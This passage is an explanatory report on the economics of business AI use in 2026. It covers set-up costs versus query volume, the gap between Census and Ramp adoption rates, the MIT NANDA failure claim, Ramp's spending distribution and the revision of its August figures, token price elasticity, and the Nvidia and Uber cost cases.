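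After launch, the retailer still has to retest the AI whenever the refund policy changes or the supplier replaces the model. These costs hardly depend on the number of queries, so they add most to the cost per query when a system gets little use.

Employees can also avoid using a system their firm has paid for. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA initiative, describes a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool. She kept drafting in ChatGPT because she could guide it until she got what she needed.

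### The same set-up cost over 5,000 and 500,000 queries

The retailer's case depends mainly on how many queries it receives while the system is in use. The next table compares two retailers that each spend $300,000 and keep the system for five years.

| | 5,000 queries | 500,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per query before set-up | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Set-up per query (F/N) | $60.00 | $0.60 |
| Saving per query | −$57.00 | $2.40 |
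| Total saving over five years | −$285,000 | $1,200,000 |

The small retailer gets about four queries per working day and would lose $56.80 on each query even if tokens were free. It would need 100,000 queries to break even. The same need for high volume explains why Svanberg and colleagues found custom vision systems worthwhile mainly for very large firms.

A small firm can still justify a custom system if each task takes enough labour. Automating the two-hour task in the first section's base example saves $55 before set-up costs, so the firm would recover a $300,000 set-up cost after about 5,500 tasks.

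Volume helps only if the tasks are alike. If the large retailer's 500,000 queries fall into a few common types, the same links and rules serve nearly all of them. Spending an extra $10,000 to automate a rare type of query pays off only if that type comes up more than about 3,300 times, so the retailer should leave most of the rare types to people.

Ready-made services let small firms share the set-up cost. Suppose a supplier spends $3 million connecting its AI to the most common online-shop software and sells the service to 1,000 retailers, or $3,000 per retailer. It recovers this by charging $1 per resolved query, which averages 60 cents across all queries. Each retailer also spends $6,000 on its own rules and training. After these costs, the small retailer saves $7,000, or $1.40 per query, instead of losing $285,000. The large retailer saves about $1.29 million, slightly more than with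 its own system. A retailer would need more than about 735,000 queries for building its own system to be cheaper.

In the MIT NANDA interviews too, systems developed with an outside supplier reached full use more often than those built in-house, about 67% of the time compared with 33%. But the 52 organisations reported their own results, and firms may have bought tools for standard tasks and built their own for awkward ones.

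Large firms have the volume but often move slowly. The most successful mid-sized companies reported to MIT NANDA an average of 90 days from pilot to full use, while companies with more than $100 million in revenue took nine months or longer. The comparison is unfair because it includes only the most successful mid-sized companies but all the large ones. Still, a six-month delay would cost the large retailer $150,000 in savings, equal to half its set-up cost.

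### How far adoption has gone

The Census Bureau and Ramp give very different adoption rates. In the Bureau's survey, 25.0% of US employers reported using AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Kharazian reports that 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in October.

The next table breaks these rates down by sector and firm size. The Census figures for the first three sectors come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Those for firm size are averages of six surveys, calculated by Willison in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The Ramp figures are for September.

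| Group | Census Bureau | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% (May) | 79.9% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% (May) | 73.7% |
| Retail | About 14% (May) | 49.9% |
| Health care | 25.3% (1 November) | 42.5% |
| Large firms | 40.7% (250 or more employees, to 4 October) | 65.7% |
| Small firms | 23.3% (one to four employees, to 4 October) | 50.0% |

The size groups match only roughly because Ramp also uses revenue to classify firms. Ramp's rate is at least 17 percentage points higher in every row, so a different mix of sectors cannot explain the whole gap.

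Part of the gap comes from what each source counts. Ramp counts a business if it paid anything for AI during the month, even for one employee's subscription. The Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks, and whoever answers may not know what every employee does. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* allows a rough test of how much this matters. Last winter, 17.9% of US businesses told the Bureau that they used AI, while 22.6% said their employees had used it for work in the past six months. Ramp put adoption at 46.6% in December 2025. Asking about employees' use over six months therefore narrows the gap of almost 29 points by less than five.

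Free use cannot explain the rest of the gap, because Ramp's figure is already the higher one and leaves out free tools and employees' personal accounts. Counting them would widen the gap. The difference in samples is a more likely explanation. Ramp's data cover only its own customers, and firms that choose its expense software are probably quicker to buy AI as well, whereas the Census Bureau aims to represent all employers outside farming. About 117,000 businesses answered the Bureau's detailed questions on AI between November 2025 and February 2026, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10%. If AI users were more or less willing to reply than other firms, the Bureau's estimate would be off.

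The Census figure is the better guide to the whole economy, while Ramp's is more useful for tracking what a fairly eager group of firms buys each month.

Other surveys report higher adoption partly because they give large firms more weight. If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each do not, 10% of firms use it but 91% of employees work for a firm that does. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve note that puts late-2025 adoption at 18% of firms in the Census survey, 41% of workers in a survey of individuals, and 78% in the Atlanta Fed's survey, which weights firms by headcount. Weighting explains only part of the gap, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting the Census survey by employment raises its figure from 18% to just 32%.

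Changes in the Census Bureau's questions also make the trend look steeper than it was. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which many respondents would not have thought included marketing or accounts. About 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI used in any business function, and by February 2026 the figure was about 30%. The new wording probably explains most of that increase.

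In October 2026, the Bureau changed the wording again to comply with an executive order, this time to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The change seems to have had little effect on the answers, since the rate was 24.6% before it and 24.2% and then 25.0% afterwards.

All these rates include firms that have hardly begun to change how they work. Of the firms using AI in the Census survey, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. In North Carolina, whose results closely track the country's, 63% of businesses using AI had made no operational changes to support it, according to the NC Department of Commerce. Only 16% had developed new workflows, and 16% had trained staff. Most adopters have therefore spent very little on set-up, since they have bought subscriptions or their employees use free tools.

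In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens and Kharazian (2026) looked for agents that work around the clock. If businesses used AI evenly through the week, Sunday would account for 14.3% of tokens. Its share was 9.8% in late 2025 and fell to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The weekly pattern is good evidence that people start the work but weaker evidence that they supervise it closely, because an agent that runs alone for five hours on a Tuesday looks the same in these data as one an employee watches.

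### Do 95% of AI projects fail?

The best-known claim about failed AI projects, from MIT NANDA's 2025 report, is that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), investors took this as a judgement on AI as a whole and sold shares, although that was not quite the research's conclusion.

MIT NANDA drew on surveys, interviews with 52 organisations and a review of 300 publicly announced projects. Sixty per cent of organisations had considered AI tools made for a particular kind of work, 20 per cent had run a pilot, and 5 per cent had put a tool into regular use. MIT NANDA counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had produced a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit.

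On these numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The 95% includes 40 organisations that never considered such a tool and another 40 that considered one but did not try it. MIT NANDA also uses 5% for the share of pilots that earn millions of dollars, which is a much stricter measure.

The claim of no return also leaves out general chatbots. Nearly 40% of organisations had deployed tools such as ChatGPT, and about 83% of pilots of these tools led to regular use. MIT NANDA says they mainly make individuals more productive and do not improve profits. But the report also describes large savings at some firms, including $2 million to $10 million a year from ending outside contracts for customer service and document processing.

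The researchers call their figures "directionally accurate" and warn that definitions of success varied between organisations. Some pilots may simply have been unfinished, because large companies took nine months or longer. MIT NANDA also has an interest in the diagnosis, since it blames AI tools that cannot remember or learn and promotes its own framework as part of the solution. The figures support the conclusion that firms found it hard to bring specialised AI tools into regular use in early 2025. They cannot show how many AI projects lose money, and they are too old to describe the tools of late 2026.

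Gartner, a research and advisory company, forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of projects using AI agents by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The forecast can't be checked yet, because its deadline is still a year away. Gartner also published a poll of more than 3,400 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested in agents, but the answers are weak evidence of how many projects will be cancelled.

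Cancelling a project early can also be sensible. If the large retailer ran four pilots at $30,000 each and only one succeeded, the three failures would cost $90,000, while the successful one would save $1.2 million. A firm loses much more if it cancels after paying for the software links and training, so a failure rate is of little use without the stage at which the projects were cancelled.

*State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), a study by the technology consultancy ISG, found that 31% of the AI uses it examined had reached full production, twice the share in 2024. Only one in four projects achieved the expected return on growth. ISG examined projects that firms had already prioritised, so the share reaching production is probably lower among all the AI ideas firms try. Even so, the doubling suggests firms were getting better at finishing deployments.

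### The obstacles that firms report

The Census survey has a far larger sample than these studies, and its results suggest that price deters few non-users. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports that, among businesses in the state that did not plan to use AI in the next six months, 63% said it did not apply to their business, 22% said they knew too little about it, and 22% had concerns about privacy or security. Only 7% said it was too expensive, and 6% said they lacked skilled staff. Respondents could give several reasons.

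Smith concludes that relevance is a bigger barrier to adoption than cost. That is probably right for subscriptions, which cost little. But a business that has never priced a custom system would have no reason to name its cost as a barrier. A small business may also say AI isn't relevant because the business has too few similar tasks to recover the set-up cost, in which case cost and relevance are the same problem.

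Managers and users surveyed by MIT NANDA said the most frequent obstacle to deploying AI was reluctance to adopt new tools, followed by the quality of the AI's output. Nearly half of workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or worry about privacy and security, according to a Gallup survey described in *Why your employees aren’t using AI* (Jones, 2026). Others are reluctant because they fear that AI will replace them or because they feel unprepared to use it.

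Training may help employees who feel unprepared, but it will do little for those with an ethical objection. If half the employees avoid a tool that depends on them to start each task, it handles half as many tasks and the set-up cost per task doubles. A support system that answers customers directly avoids this problem, although the employees who take over when it fails can still make it work badly.

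Businesses that used AI in more ways and invested more in it tended to perform better, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. This is weak evidence that the investment improved their performance, since successful firms can afford to experiment more.

### Higher costs and delayed savings

Some bottlenecks, such as disorganised data or an old order system, raise the set-up cost, while others, such as a backlog of legal reviews, mainly delay the savings. Savings are worth less the later they arrive. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $300,000 saved two years from now is worth about $248,000 today.

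The large retailer handles 100,000 queries a year, so it saves $300,000 a year before set-up costs. The table shows what the project is worth today if the retailer pays $300,000 at the start and receives the savings at the end of each of the next five years. It also shows how various problems change that value.

| Case | Present value after set-up | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | $837,000 | – |
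| Set-up costs twice as much | $537,000 | −36% |
| The whole project starts two years later | $692,000 | −17% |
| Retailer pays for set-up now, but the five years of savings start two years late | $640,000 | −24% |
| Retailer pays now and saves only in years three to five, because it replaces the system after year five | $317,000 | −62% |
| Retailer also pays $100,000 a year to keep the project team during the delay | $143,000 | −83% |

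A two-year delay does the least harm if the retailer has not yet spent anything, and it might even choose to wait. If ready-made connections halved the set-up cost during the delay, the project would be worth $816,000 today, only about $21,000 less than if it started now. The prospect of a better model is a weaker reason to wait, because a retailer that rents its model can usually switch models later without rebuilding everything else.

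Delays cost the most after a firm has paid for most of the set-up, especially if the system will soon be out of date. Firms should therefore settle security, legal responsibility and access to old software before paying for training and a full set of connections. Some of this work would be wasted if the pilot then failed, but a legal review costs far less than a finished system that the firm isn't allowed to use.

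Delays matter more for projects with slow returns. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) reports that large firms take five to six years to recover their investment. A project that costs $300,000 to set up and saves $55,000 a year for ten years would fall within that range, and its savings would be worth about $38,000 more today than the set-up cost. If the same savings started two years late, at the same set-up cost, the firm would lose about $21,000.

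Firms have become better at predicting when they will start using AI. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that checked businesses' forecasts in the Census survey against their answers half a year afterwards. Forecasts from the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would rise by more than a quarter, but the actual rise was 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. But a firm can meet this forecast by buying a few subscriptions, which takes much less time than connecting AI to its order system.

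## What corporate spending data show

In an adoption rate, a firm with one $20 subscription counts the same as a firm whose AI agents run all day. Ramp's payment records, the source of many of the prices above, show how much American firms pay for AI, as does a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The two sources cover different firms and count different costs, so their numbers need to be compared with care.

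### How Ramp measures spending

Ramp issues corporate cards and pays bills for more than 85,000 American businesses. Its software reads their receipts and invoices, identifies AI products by the seller's name and the items listed, and adds up what each firm paid for them in a month. Ramp divides that sum by the firm's total headcount and leaves out firms that paid nothing for AI.

Ramp publishes the median AI spending of all firms that pay for AI, of the top 10% of spenders and of the top 1%. The "top 1%" figure is the spending of a firm in the middle of that group, which outspends about 99.5% of paying firms. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI, so the top 1% contains fewer than 500 firms.

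Ramp's data record actual payments, so they are more reliable than people's memory of what they spent. Their main weakness, as the adoption figures showed, is that Ramp's customers are keener on AI than most employers. More than half of the businesses on Ramp paid for AI in September, but the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) applies that figure to all businesses.

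Ramp's records also have gaps. They miss free tools, which makes a firm's use of AI look lighter but doesn't affect its spending figures. Those figures do leave out AI features built into other software, as the St. Louis Fed notes. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, adds that card data miss contracts signed directly with suppliers and purchases through cloud companies' marketplaces, where Anthropic makes nearly half its sales. Ramp processes invoices as well as card payments, but if a company buys Claude through its cloud provider, Ramp may see only a cloud bill. Large companies probably account for most of the missing spending.

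Ramp's token prices and volumes come only from users of its token software, which imports usage data directly from AI suppliers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* describes this group as leaning slightly more towards technology firms than the main sample.

Ramp sells spending controls, so it gains customers when finance managers worry about AI bills. But it publishes its definitions and revised figures, so outsiders can check some of its claims.

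### What the Atlanta Fed asked executives

*How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 survey in which the Atlanta Fed asked senior executives how much their firms had spent on AI in 2025 and expected to spend in 2026. The Fed told them to include software, subscriptions, hardware, worker training and support from IT staff.

This definition is much wider than Ramp's. The executives' answers include a good part of the set-up cost in the formula for the saving per task, whereas Ramp's figures cover little beyond the model bill. Neither source includes the hours that employees spend checking and redoing AI work. In GDPval, checking one GPT-5 output cost more than a hundred times as much as producing it, so a firm's total cost of using AI could be far higher than either measure.

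Few firms track AI spending separately, so the executives surveyed had to estimate it, and they may have counted different shares of IT employees' salaries. The answers for 2026 are also forecasts, made in the spring when enthusiasm for heavy token use was near its peak.

Executives expected spending to rise from an average of $1,358 per employee in 2025 to $2,068 in 2026. These averages give large employers more weight. Barrero and colleagues also capped answers at the 99th percentile to limit the influence of extreme answers. Without that cap, the 2026 average would be $3,108.

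Spending varied widely by industry. Executives in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee in 2026, 74% more than in 2025. Manufacturers expected to spend nearly $900, up from $672.

Barrero and colleagues estimated the national total for 2026 at about $280 billion by multiplying the $2,068 average by the number of private-sector employees outside farming. The unadjusted average gives roughly $420 billion, so the total depends heavily on how one treats a few extreme answers.

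They call their total "eerily close" to a figure of $285 billion from Stanford's institute for AI, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures measure different things. Stanford HAI's AI Index puts private investment in American AI companies at $285.9 billion in 2025, which is mainly money from investors to start-ups such as OpenAI. The Atlanta Fed asked what ordinary firms spend on using AI, so neither total can confirm the other.

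### The typical firm and the heaviest spenders

Among firms on Ramp that pay for AI, the median spent $16.32 per employee on it in October 2026, according to Kharazian. The figure was $801 for the top 10% and $10,199 for the top 1%. The table converts these monthly amounts to annual rates and compares them with the cost of a full-time private-sector worker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put that cost at $54.00 an hour in June, or $108,000 for 2,000 hours of work.

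| Group | AI spending per employee per year | Share of a full-time worker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta Fed: more than half of firms | $200 or less | 0.2% or less |
| Atlanta Fed: average | $2,068 | 1.9% |
| Atlanta Fed: top tenth | $2,800 or more | 2.6% or more |
| Ramp: median paying firm | $196 | 0.2% |
| Ramp: top 10% | $9,612 | 8.9% |
| Ramp: top 1% | $122,390 | 113% |

Both sources show that a typical firm spends very little on AI. Their figures for the top tenth aren't directly comparable, because the Atlanta Fed's $2,800 is the minimum for the top tenth, while Ramp's $9,612 is the middle of its top tenth. Ramp also counts only firms that pay for AI, and its customers are keener on AI than firms in general.

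In the last row, the median firm in Ramp's top 1% spends more on AI per employee than the average full-time American worker costs. This is weak evidence that AI costs more than people, because these firms employ many engineers, who earn far more than average. In spring, when the group spent $7,449 a month per employee, Ramp's comparison with engineers' pay implied a typical salary above $14,900 a month. October's AI spending is less than 69% of that salary, even before benefits are added.

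At $54 an hour for labour, the median firm would recover its monthly AI spending of $16.32 per employee if AI saved each employee 18 minutes a month. The top 10% would need to save about 15 hours per employee, and the top 1% would need to save 189 hours, which is more than a full-time employee works in a month. A firm in the top 1% that pays the average wage would therefore recover its spending only if AI more than doubled each employee's output, or if the firm sold something that the AI produced.

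A small amount of spending can pay for a lot of work. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per attempt in GDPval, so $16.32 would cover 21 attempts at tasks that would take a professional more than 140 hours in total. The same amount would cover only seven agent runs like the bug fix priced earlier, at $2.21 each. The median firm's spending is therefore weak evidence of how much it uses AI, and weaker evidence of how much it saves.

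### Why the average and the median tell opposite stories

If nine firms each spend $150 per employee on AI and a tenth firm of the same size spends $20,000, the average is $2,135 per employee and the median is $150. If the tenth firm doubles its spending, the average almost doubles while the median stays the same. Reports that business spending on AI is booming and reports that most businesses spend hardly anything on it can therefore both be accurate.

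Ramp's figures allow a rough version of this calculation. If all firms were the same size, and the top 1% spent $10,199 per employee a month, the next 9% spent $801 and the rest spent $16.32, the average would be $189, nearly twelve times the median. The top 1% would account for 54% of the spending and the bottom 90% for 8%. The true split is probably more uneven, because the highest spenders in each group raise its average above its median.

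An AI supplier's revenue depends on total spending, so suppliers and their investors watch the average and the top 1%. The median is the better test of whether AI is spreading through offices of every kind, as the early forecasts of labour savings assumed it would.

By that test, spending is spreading slowly from a very low base. The median paying firm spent $11.38 per employee in the spring and 43% more in October. Over the same period, spending rose 31% for the top 10% of firms and 37% for the top 1%. Kharazian describes growth outside the top 1% as sluggish. This is true in dollars, since monthly spending per employee rose by only $4.94 at the median firm and by about $2,750 for the top 1%, but the median firm kept up in percentage terms. The comparison is approximate because Ramp's sample grew during those months and Ramp revises its figures.

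The heaviest spenders had already increased their spending by more. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍* (方, 2026), their spending has tripled since January. If so, they spent roughly $3,400 per employee in January, and more than half of the year's increase came before summer.

### Who spends the money, and on what

Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from firms on Ramp. Roytburg and others have applied this estimate to all of the two companies' business revenue. That goes further than the data allow, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies, and Ramp cannot see those purchases. Counting customers such as a large bank that buys through its cloud provider would change the distribution, though it would still be far from even.

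Concentration on this scale makes total spending vulnerable to cuts by the top firms. If the top 1% cut their spending by 10%, the total would fall by 8%, and all the other firms would have to spend 40% more to make up for it. Kharazian describes the top firms as largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies, so a bad year for start-up funding could make many of them cut back at once.

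Some corporate AI spending has little to do with replacing a company's own workers. A start-up that sells an AI legal assistant pays for tokens each time a customer asks a question, so those tokens are a cost of providing the product. If the start-up has ten employees and thousands of customers, its AI spending per employee will be very high, whether or not AI does any of the employees' work. Ramp's headline measure combines this spending with spending on the coding tools and chatbots that staff use.

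Ramp began breaking down spending by department in November. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that it could assign to a department, and customer support for 13.3%. Marketing, finance, legal, human resources and all other departments made up the remaining 14.7%.

AI spending is distributed very differently from what the exposure forecasts suggested. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that AI could do 46% of the work in office administration, the highest share of any field. Three years later, most of the money in Ramp's data goes on software development. A firm can give a developer a coding agent with little set-up, and automatic tests catch many of the agent's mistakes, whereas an administrator's work is spread over many systems and is harder to check. Coding agents also use vast numbers of tokens, so engineering's share of spending is probably larger than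 its share of the time AI saves.

Customer support is the main exception to engineering's dominance. Its share rose from 0.8% in June, and if the total that Ramp could classify stayed about the same, support teams spent nearly 17 times as much in October as in June. Kharazian thinks customer service chatbots may be responsible. Because so few firms do most of the spending in the sample, a few big deployments could produce such a jump, so it may not mean that thousands of firms have automated their help desks.

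Kharazian expects customer support teams to choose fast, cheap models, so support may never earn AI suppliers as much as coding does. Lower spending benefits the firms themselves. The retailer in the previous section, for example, avoided $3.60 of labour with each attempt, which cost it 20 cents.

### The August decline that later data erased

In September, Ramp reported that monthly spending per employee among the top 1% had fallen 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Roytburg's article for Fortune described the group's spending as tapering off and included the fall among the signs of a "crack" in the case for the AI boom.

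By early November, Ramp's dashboard put August spending at $8,568. Invoices and other payments that arrived late had raised the estimate by 19%. The earlier estimate had shown a fall from July, but the revised one was 7% above that July figure.

| Month in 2026 | Earlier figure for the top 1% | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| July | about $7,400 | $7,976 |
| August | $7,205 | $8,568 |
| September | $9,568 | about $9,360 |
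| October | $10,199 | – |

Ramp had warned when it announced the decline that August's figure might change. It noted that the top 1% is a small and volatile group, and that it had just raised July's figure because of late transactions. It also suggested that the dip might be due to many engineers taking holidays in August.

The comparison between July and August was biased towards a fall because July's figure had been updated with an extra month of late payments and August's had not. The first estimates for both months show a decline of 2.6%, from about $7,400 to $7,205, while the later estimates show a rise of 7.4%.

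Even that rise is uncertain, because Ramp may have revised July's figure upward again. If Ramp later raised July by the same 19% as August, to about $9,500, the original 9.7% decline would reappear. September would then be roughly level with July, and October would still be the highest month. At most, the data could support a short dip.

Some claims of a decline persisted after the revision. On 4 November, *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), published by SaaStr, a site for software businesses, put the heaviest spenders' peak in July. Ramp would have to raise its July estimate of $7,976 by at least 28% for July to remain the peak, given October's figure. SaaStr has better evidence for linking the summer to slower growth at Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue increased by $6.9 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third.

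Ramp's revisions can also lower a figure. Kharazian reported that the top 1% spent 9% more in October than in September, which implies a September figure of about $9,360, 2% less than the dashboard had shown. The rise would be less than 7% if measured against the dashboard's September figure. With errors of this size, a single month's change in the top 1% means very little until Ramp has had time to revise it. The median and the top 10% are steadier because they depend on more firms.

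Ramp also concluded in the summer that businesses were reaching the limit of what they would spend on AI, which now looks premature. It based this on sales of Anthropic's Fable 5, then the strongest model on sale, which a month after launch made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars. Businesses may well have reached a limit on what they would pay per token for slightly better results, but the top 1% spent 38% more per employee in October than in Ramp's first estimate for July. The share of token spending that went to the most advanced models also rose, from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October.

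### Splitting spending into price and volume

October's 1.65% rise in AI spending on Ramp, which took the total to a new peak, hides two large movements in opposite directions. Firms used many more tokens and paid much less for each. Writing each change as the new amount divided by the old one gives

**Change in spending = change in volume × change in price**

In Ramp's token data, businesses used 37.1% more tokens in the week ending 23 October than in the week ending 25 September, but spent only 8.9% more on them, so the average price per token fell by about 21%. Caching and cheaper models caused much of the fall in prices over the year (see the section on token prices).

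Ramp's dashboard also shows a 26.8% fall in price over the same four weeks, but it covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the price of all tokens had fallen that much, a 37.1% rise in volume would have left spending flat. The narrower coverage cannot explain the whole difference, because the two suppliers provided about 97% of the tokens, and combining their shares of spending and volume with the totals again gives a fall of 21%. Ramp probably calculates its published price from a slightly different set of payments or tokens. The 21% is the safer figure for separating the effects of price and volume on spending, because it comes from the same totals as the 8.9%, and Kharazian gives the same figure for the monthly fall in the average price.

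The 8.9% figure compares token spending in two single weeks at firms that use Ramp's token software, while the 1.65% figure compares all AI payments, including subscriptions, in two whole months across the main sample, so the two need not conflict. The monthly figure is the better guide to what firms spend, and the weekly data are useful mainly for showing how price and volume moved.

### Does cheaper AI lead firms to spend more?

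In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal use had risen sharply after James Watt introduced a steam engine that needed less coal for the same work. Cheaper steam power had made many new uses worthwhile. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and it has become the standard argument that cheaper tokens will not reduce companies' AI bills.

*Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, who argued in the spring that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and automating more work. Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. Together, those figures mean spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. The analysts thought that companies were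 upgrading to better models instead of keeping the savings, and that agents were using more tokens on each request.

Jevons was writing about the quantity of coal, and a rise in quantity does not guarantee a rise in spending. If the price halves, spending rises only if use more than doubles. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises total spending if elasticity is above 1, leaves it unchanged at 1, and lowers it below 1, even though people may still be using more. Tunguz gives the example of lighting, where use grew to 25,000 times its earlier level while spending stayed flat as a share of the economy.

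A second set of data on this comes from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares the week of 5 January with the week of 16 November, and the latest four weeks with the previous four. The table shows these figures beside Bain's and Ramp's.

| Data | Rise in tokens needed to keep spending level | Actual rise in tokens | Change in spending |
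|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, December 2024 to December 2025 | 2 times | 5.5 times | 2.75 times |
| OpenRouter, January to November 2026 | 5.8 times | 44 times | 7.6 times |
| Ramp, four weeks to 23 October 2026 | 26% | 37% | +9% |
| OpenRouter, latest four weeks, November 2026 | 39% | 39% | 0% |

Over the longer periods, use rose enough to multiply spending several times. In the recent periods, use rose just enough to keep spending level or slightly higher. OpenRouter's own estimate of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to mid-November. These data still fit Jevons's prediction that use will increase, but they no longer support the claim that bills must keep rising.

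OpenRouter's customers still respond strongly to lower prices, with an elasticity of 1.2. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes this elasticity as falling ever closer to zero, but spending growth, not elasticity, is near zero. If elasticity were zero, firms would have used no more tokens when the price fell 28%, and their spending would also have fallen 28%.

OpenRouter's data cover a narrow part of the market. They exclude free models, subscriptions and purchases made directly from AI companies, and Kedrosky notes that OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers eager to try the newest models. Ramp's data show the same slowdown among a different group of buyers, which is more persuasive evidence.

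A deeper flaw in all these elasticities is that they treat every increase in use as a response to price. Tunguz calculates from Ramp's data that a 1% fall in price leads to a 4.3% rise in token use. But models improved greatly over the period and firms learned to use agents, so token use would have grown quickly even at constant prices.

Switching to agents also lowers the average price by itself. In the earlier bug-fix example, moving from a chat answer to an agent run multiplied the tokens by 636 and lowered the average price by 94%. The usual calculation would give an elasticity of about 2.4, even though no provider cut its prices. High readings from the spring may therefore reflect how fast firms adopted agents more than how they respond to price cuts. The readings may have fallen since then partly because the firms keenest on agents had already switched.

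Firms probably also respond differently when AI prices fall. According to 中财网's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, OpenRouter found that large companies tended to keep the savings, while growing companies with products built around AI used more AI. This makes sense because an insurer with a fixed number of claims to process has no use for twice as many tokens, but a start-up that sells AI services can lower its prices to attract more customers.

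A firm's labour savings depend on how it uses the extra tokens. Suppose its bill stays flat while it uses 39% more tokens. If it gives AI 39% more tasks like the base example in the first section, it saves money on each additional task. If it uses them for longer agent runs on the same tasks, it gains only when the results are more often successful or take less time to check. Payment records can't distinguish between these cases. They also can't show whether the firm employs fewer people as a result, which is why *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) combines Ramp's payment data with workforce records.

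## Companies whose AI bills outran their budgets or their payroll

Payment records show how much firms spend on AI, but not why their bills rose or what they got for the money. A few companies have described their bills in public. Journalists based the claim that AI costs more than workers largely on remarks from two of them, the AI chipmaker Nvidia and the ride-hailing company Uber. OpenAI has since published more useful figures about its own researchers, covering both the cost of AI and the results.

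### Nvidia's research team

In spring 2026, Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, told Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". He was comparing his team's computing costs with its pay, not with Nvidia's whole payroll or the wages at companies that buy AI. Tech Brew's *AI is so expensive that humans look cheap again* nevertheless cites the remark as a sign that people may be cheaper than the technology meant to automate their jobs.

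Catanzaro's team does AI research, which uses computing to train models and run experiments. No number of people could do those calculations by hand, so the team's computing bill can exceed its payroll without the computing replacing any researchers. If computing became half as expensive, the team would probably run more experiments, and its bill might not fall. The team also can't compare its bill with the cost of having people do the same work, as an insurer that uses AI to process claims can.

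High computing bills are normal for companies that develop AI. The investor Tunguz cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that firms such as Anthropic spend about 2.3 times as much on computing as on staff.

Swan AI is a better example of labour substitution, because its chief executive described the company as "scaling with intelligence, not headcount". But the size of the company's AI bill doesn't show how much work the AI did or what people would have charged for it.

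### Uber's budget

Uber is more like an ordinary customer because it buys AI tools for its own developers. The American Bazaar reports that its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, disclosed in April that the company had used up its annual AI budget in four months. *Employers cut back on AI as costs soar* (Dobson, 2026) describes the budget more narrowly, as one for AI coding. Either way, Uber was spending on average three times as fast as it had planned.

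Uber then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each coding agent. A spokesperson confirmed the cap, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). An employee who uses two tools can therefore spend $3,000 a month, though later articles often reported the cap as $1,500 per employee. Employees can track their usage on a dashboard and exceed the cap with permission.

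Uber's AI appears to have cost less than its engineers. *Uber Burned Through Its 2026 AI Budget in Four Months* (2026), published by the software vendor CloudEagle, puts the cost at $500 to $2,000 a month per engineer. The average full-time private-sector worker in the United States costs about $9,000 a month, more than four times CloudEagle's highest figure, and software engineers cost considerably more than the average worker.

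Uber's gains are harder to determine. Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* reports that 95% of Uber's engineers used the tools and that agents generated about 10% of its code. CloudEagle says AI generated 70% of the code. The two figures may measure different things, since an engineer can accept an AI's suggestions without handing the whole task to an agent. Neither figure measures hours saved. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said that the link between token spending and business results was unclear and that the costs were becoming harder to justify.

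### Bad forecast, high value or waste?

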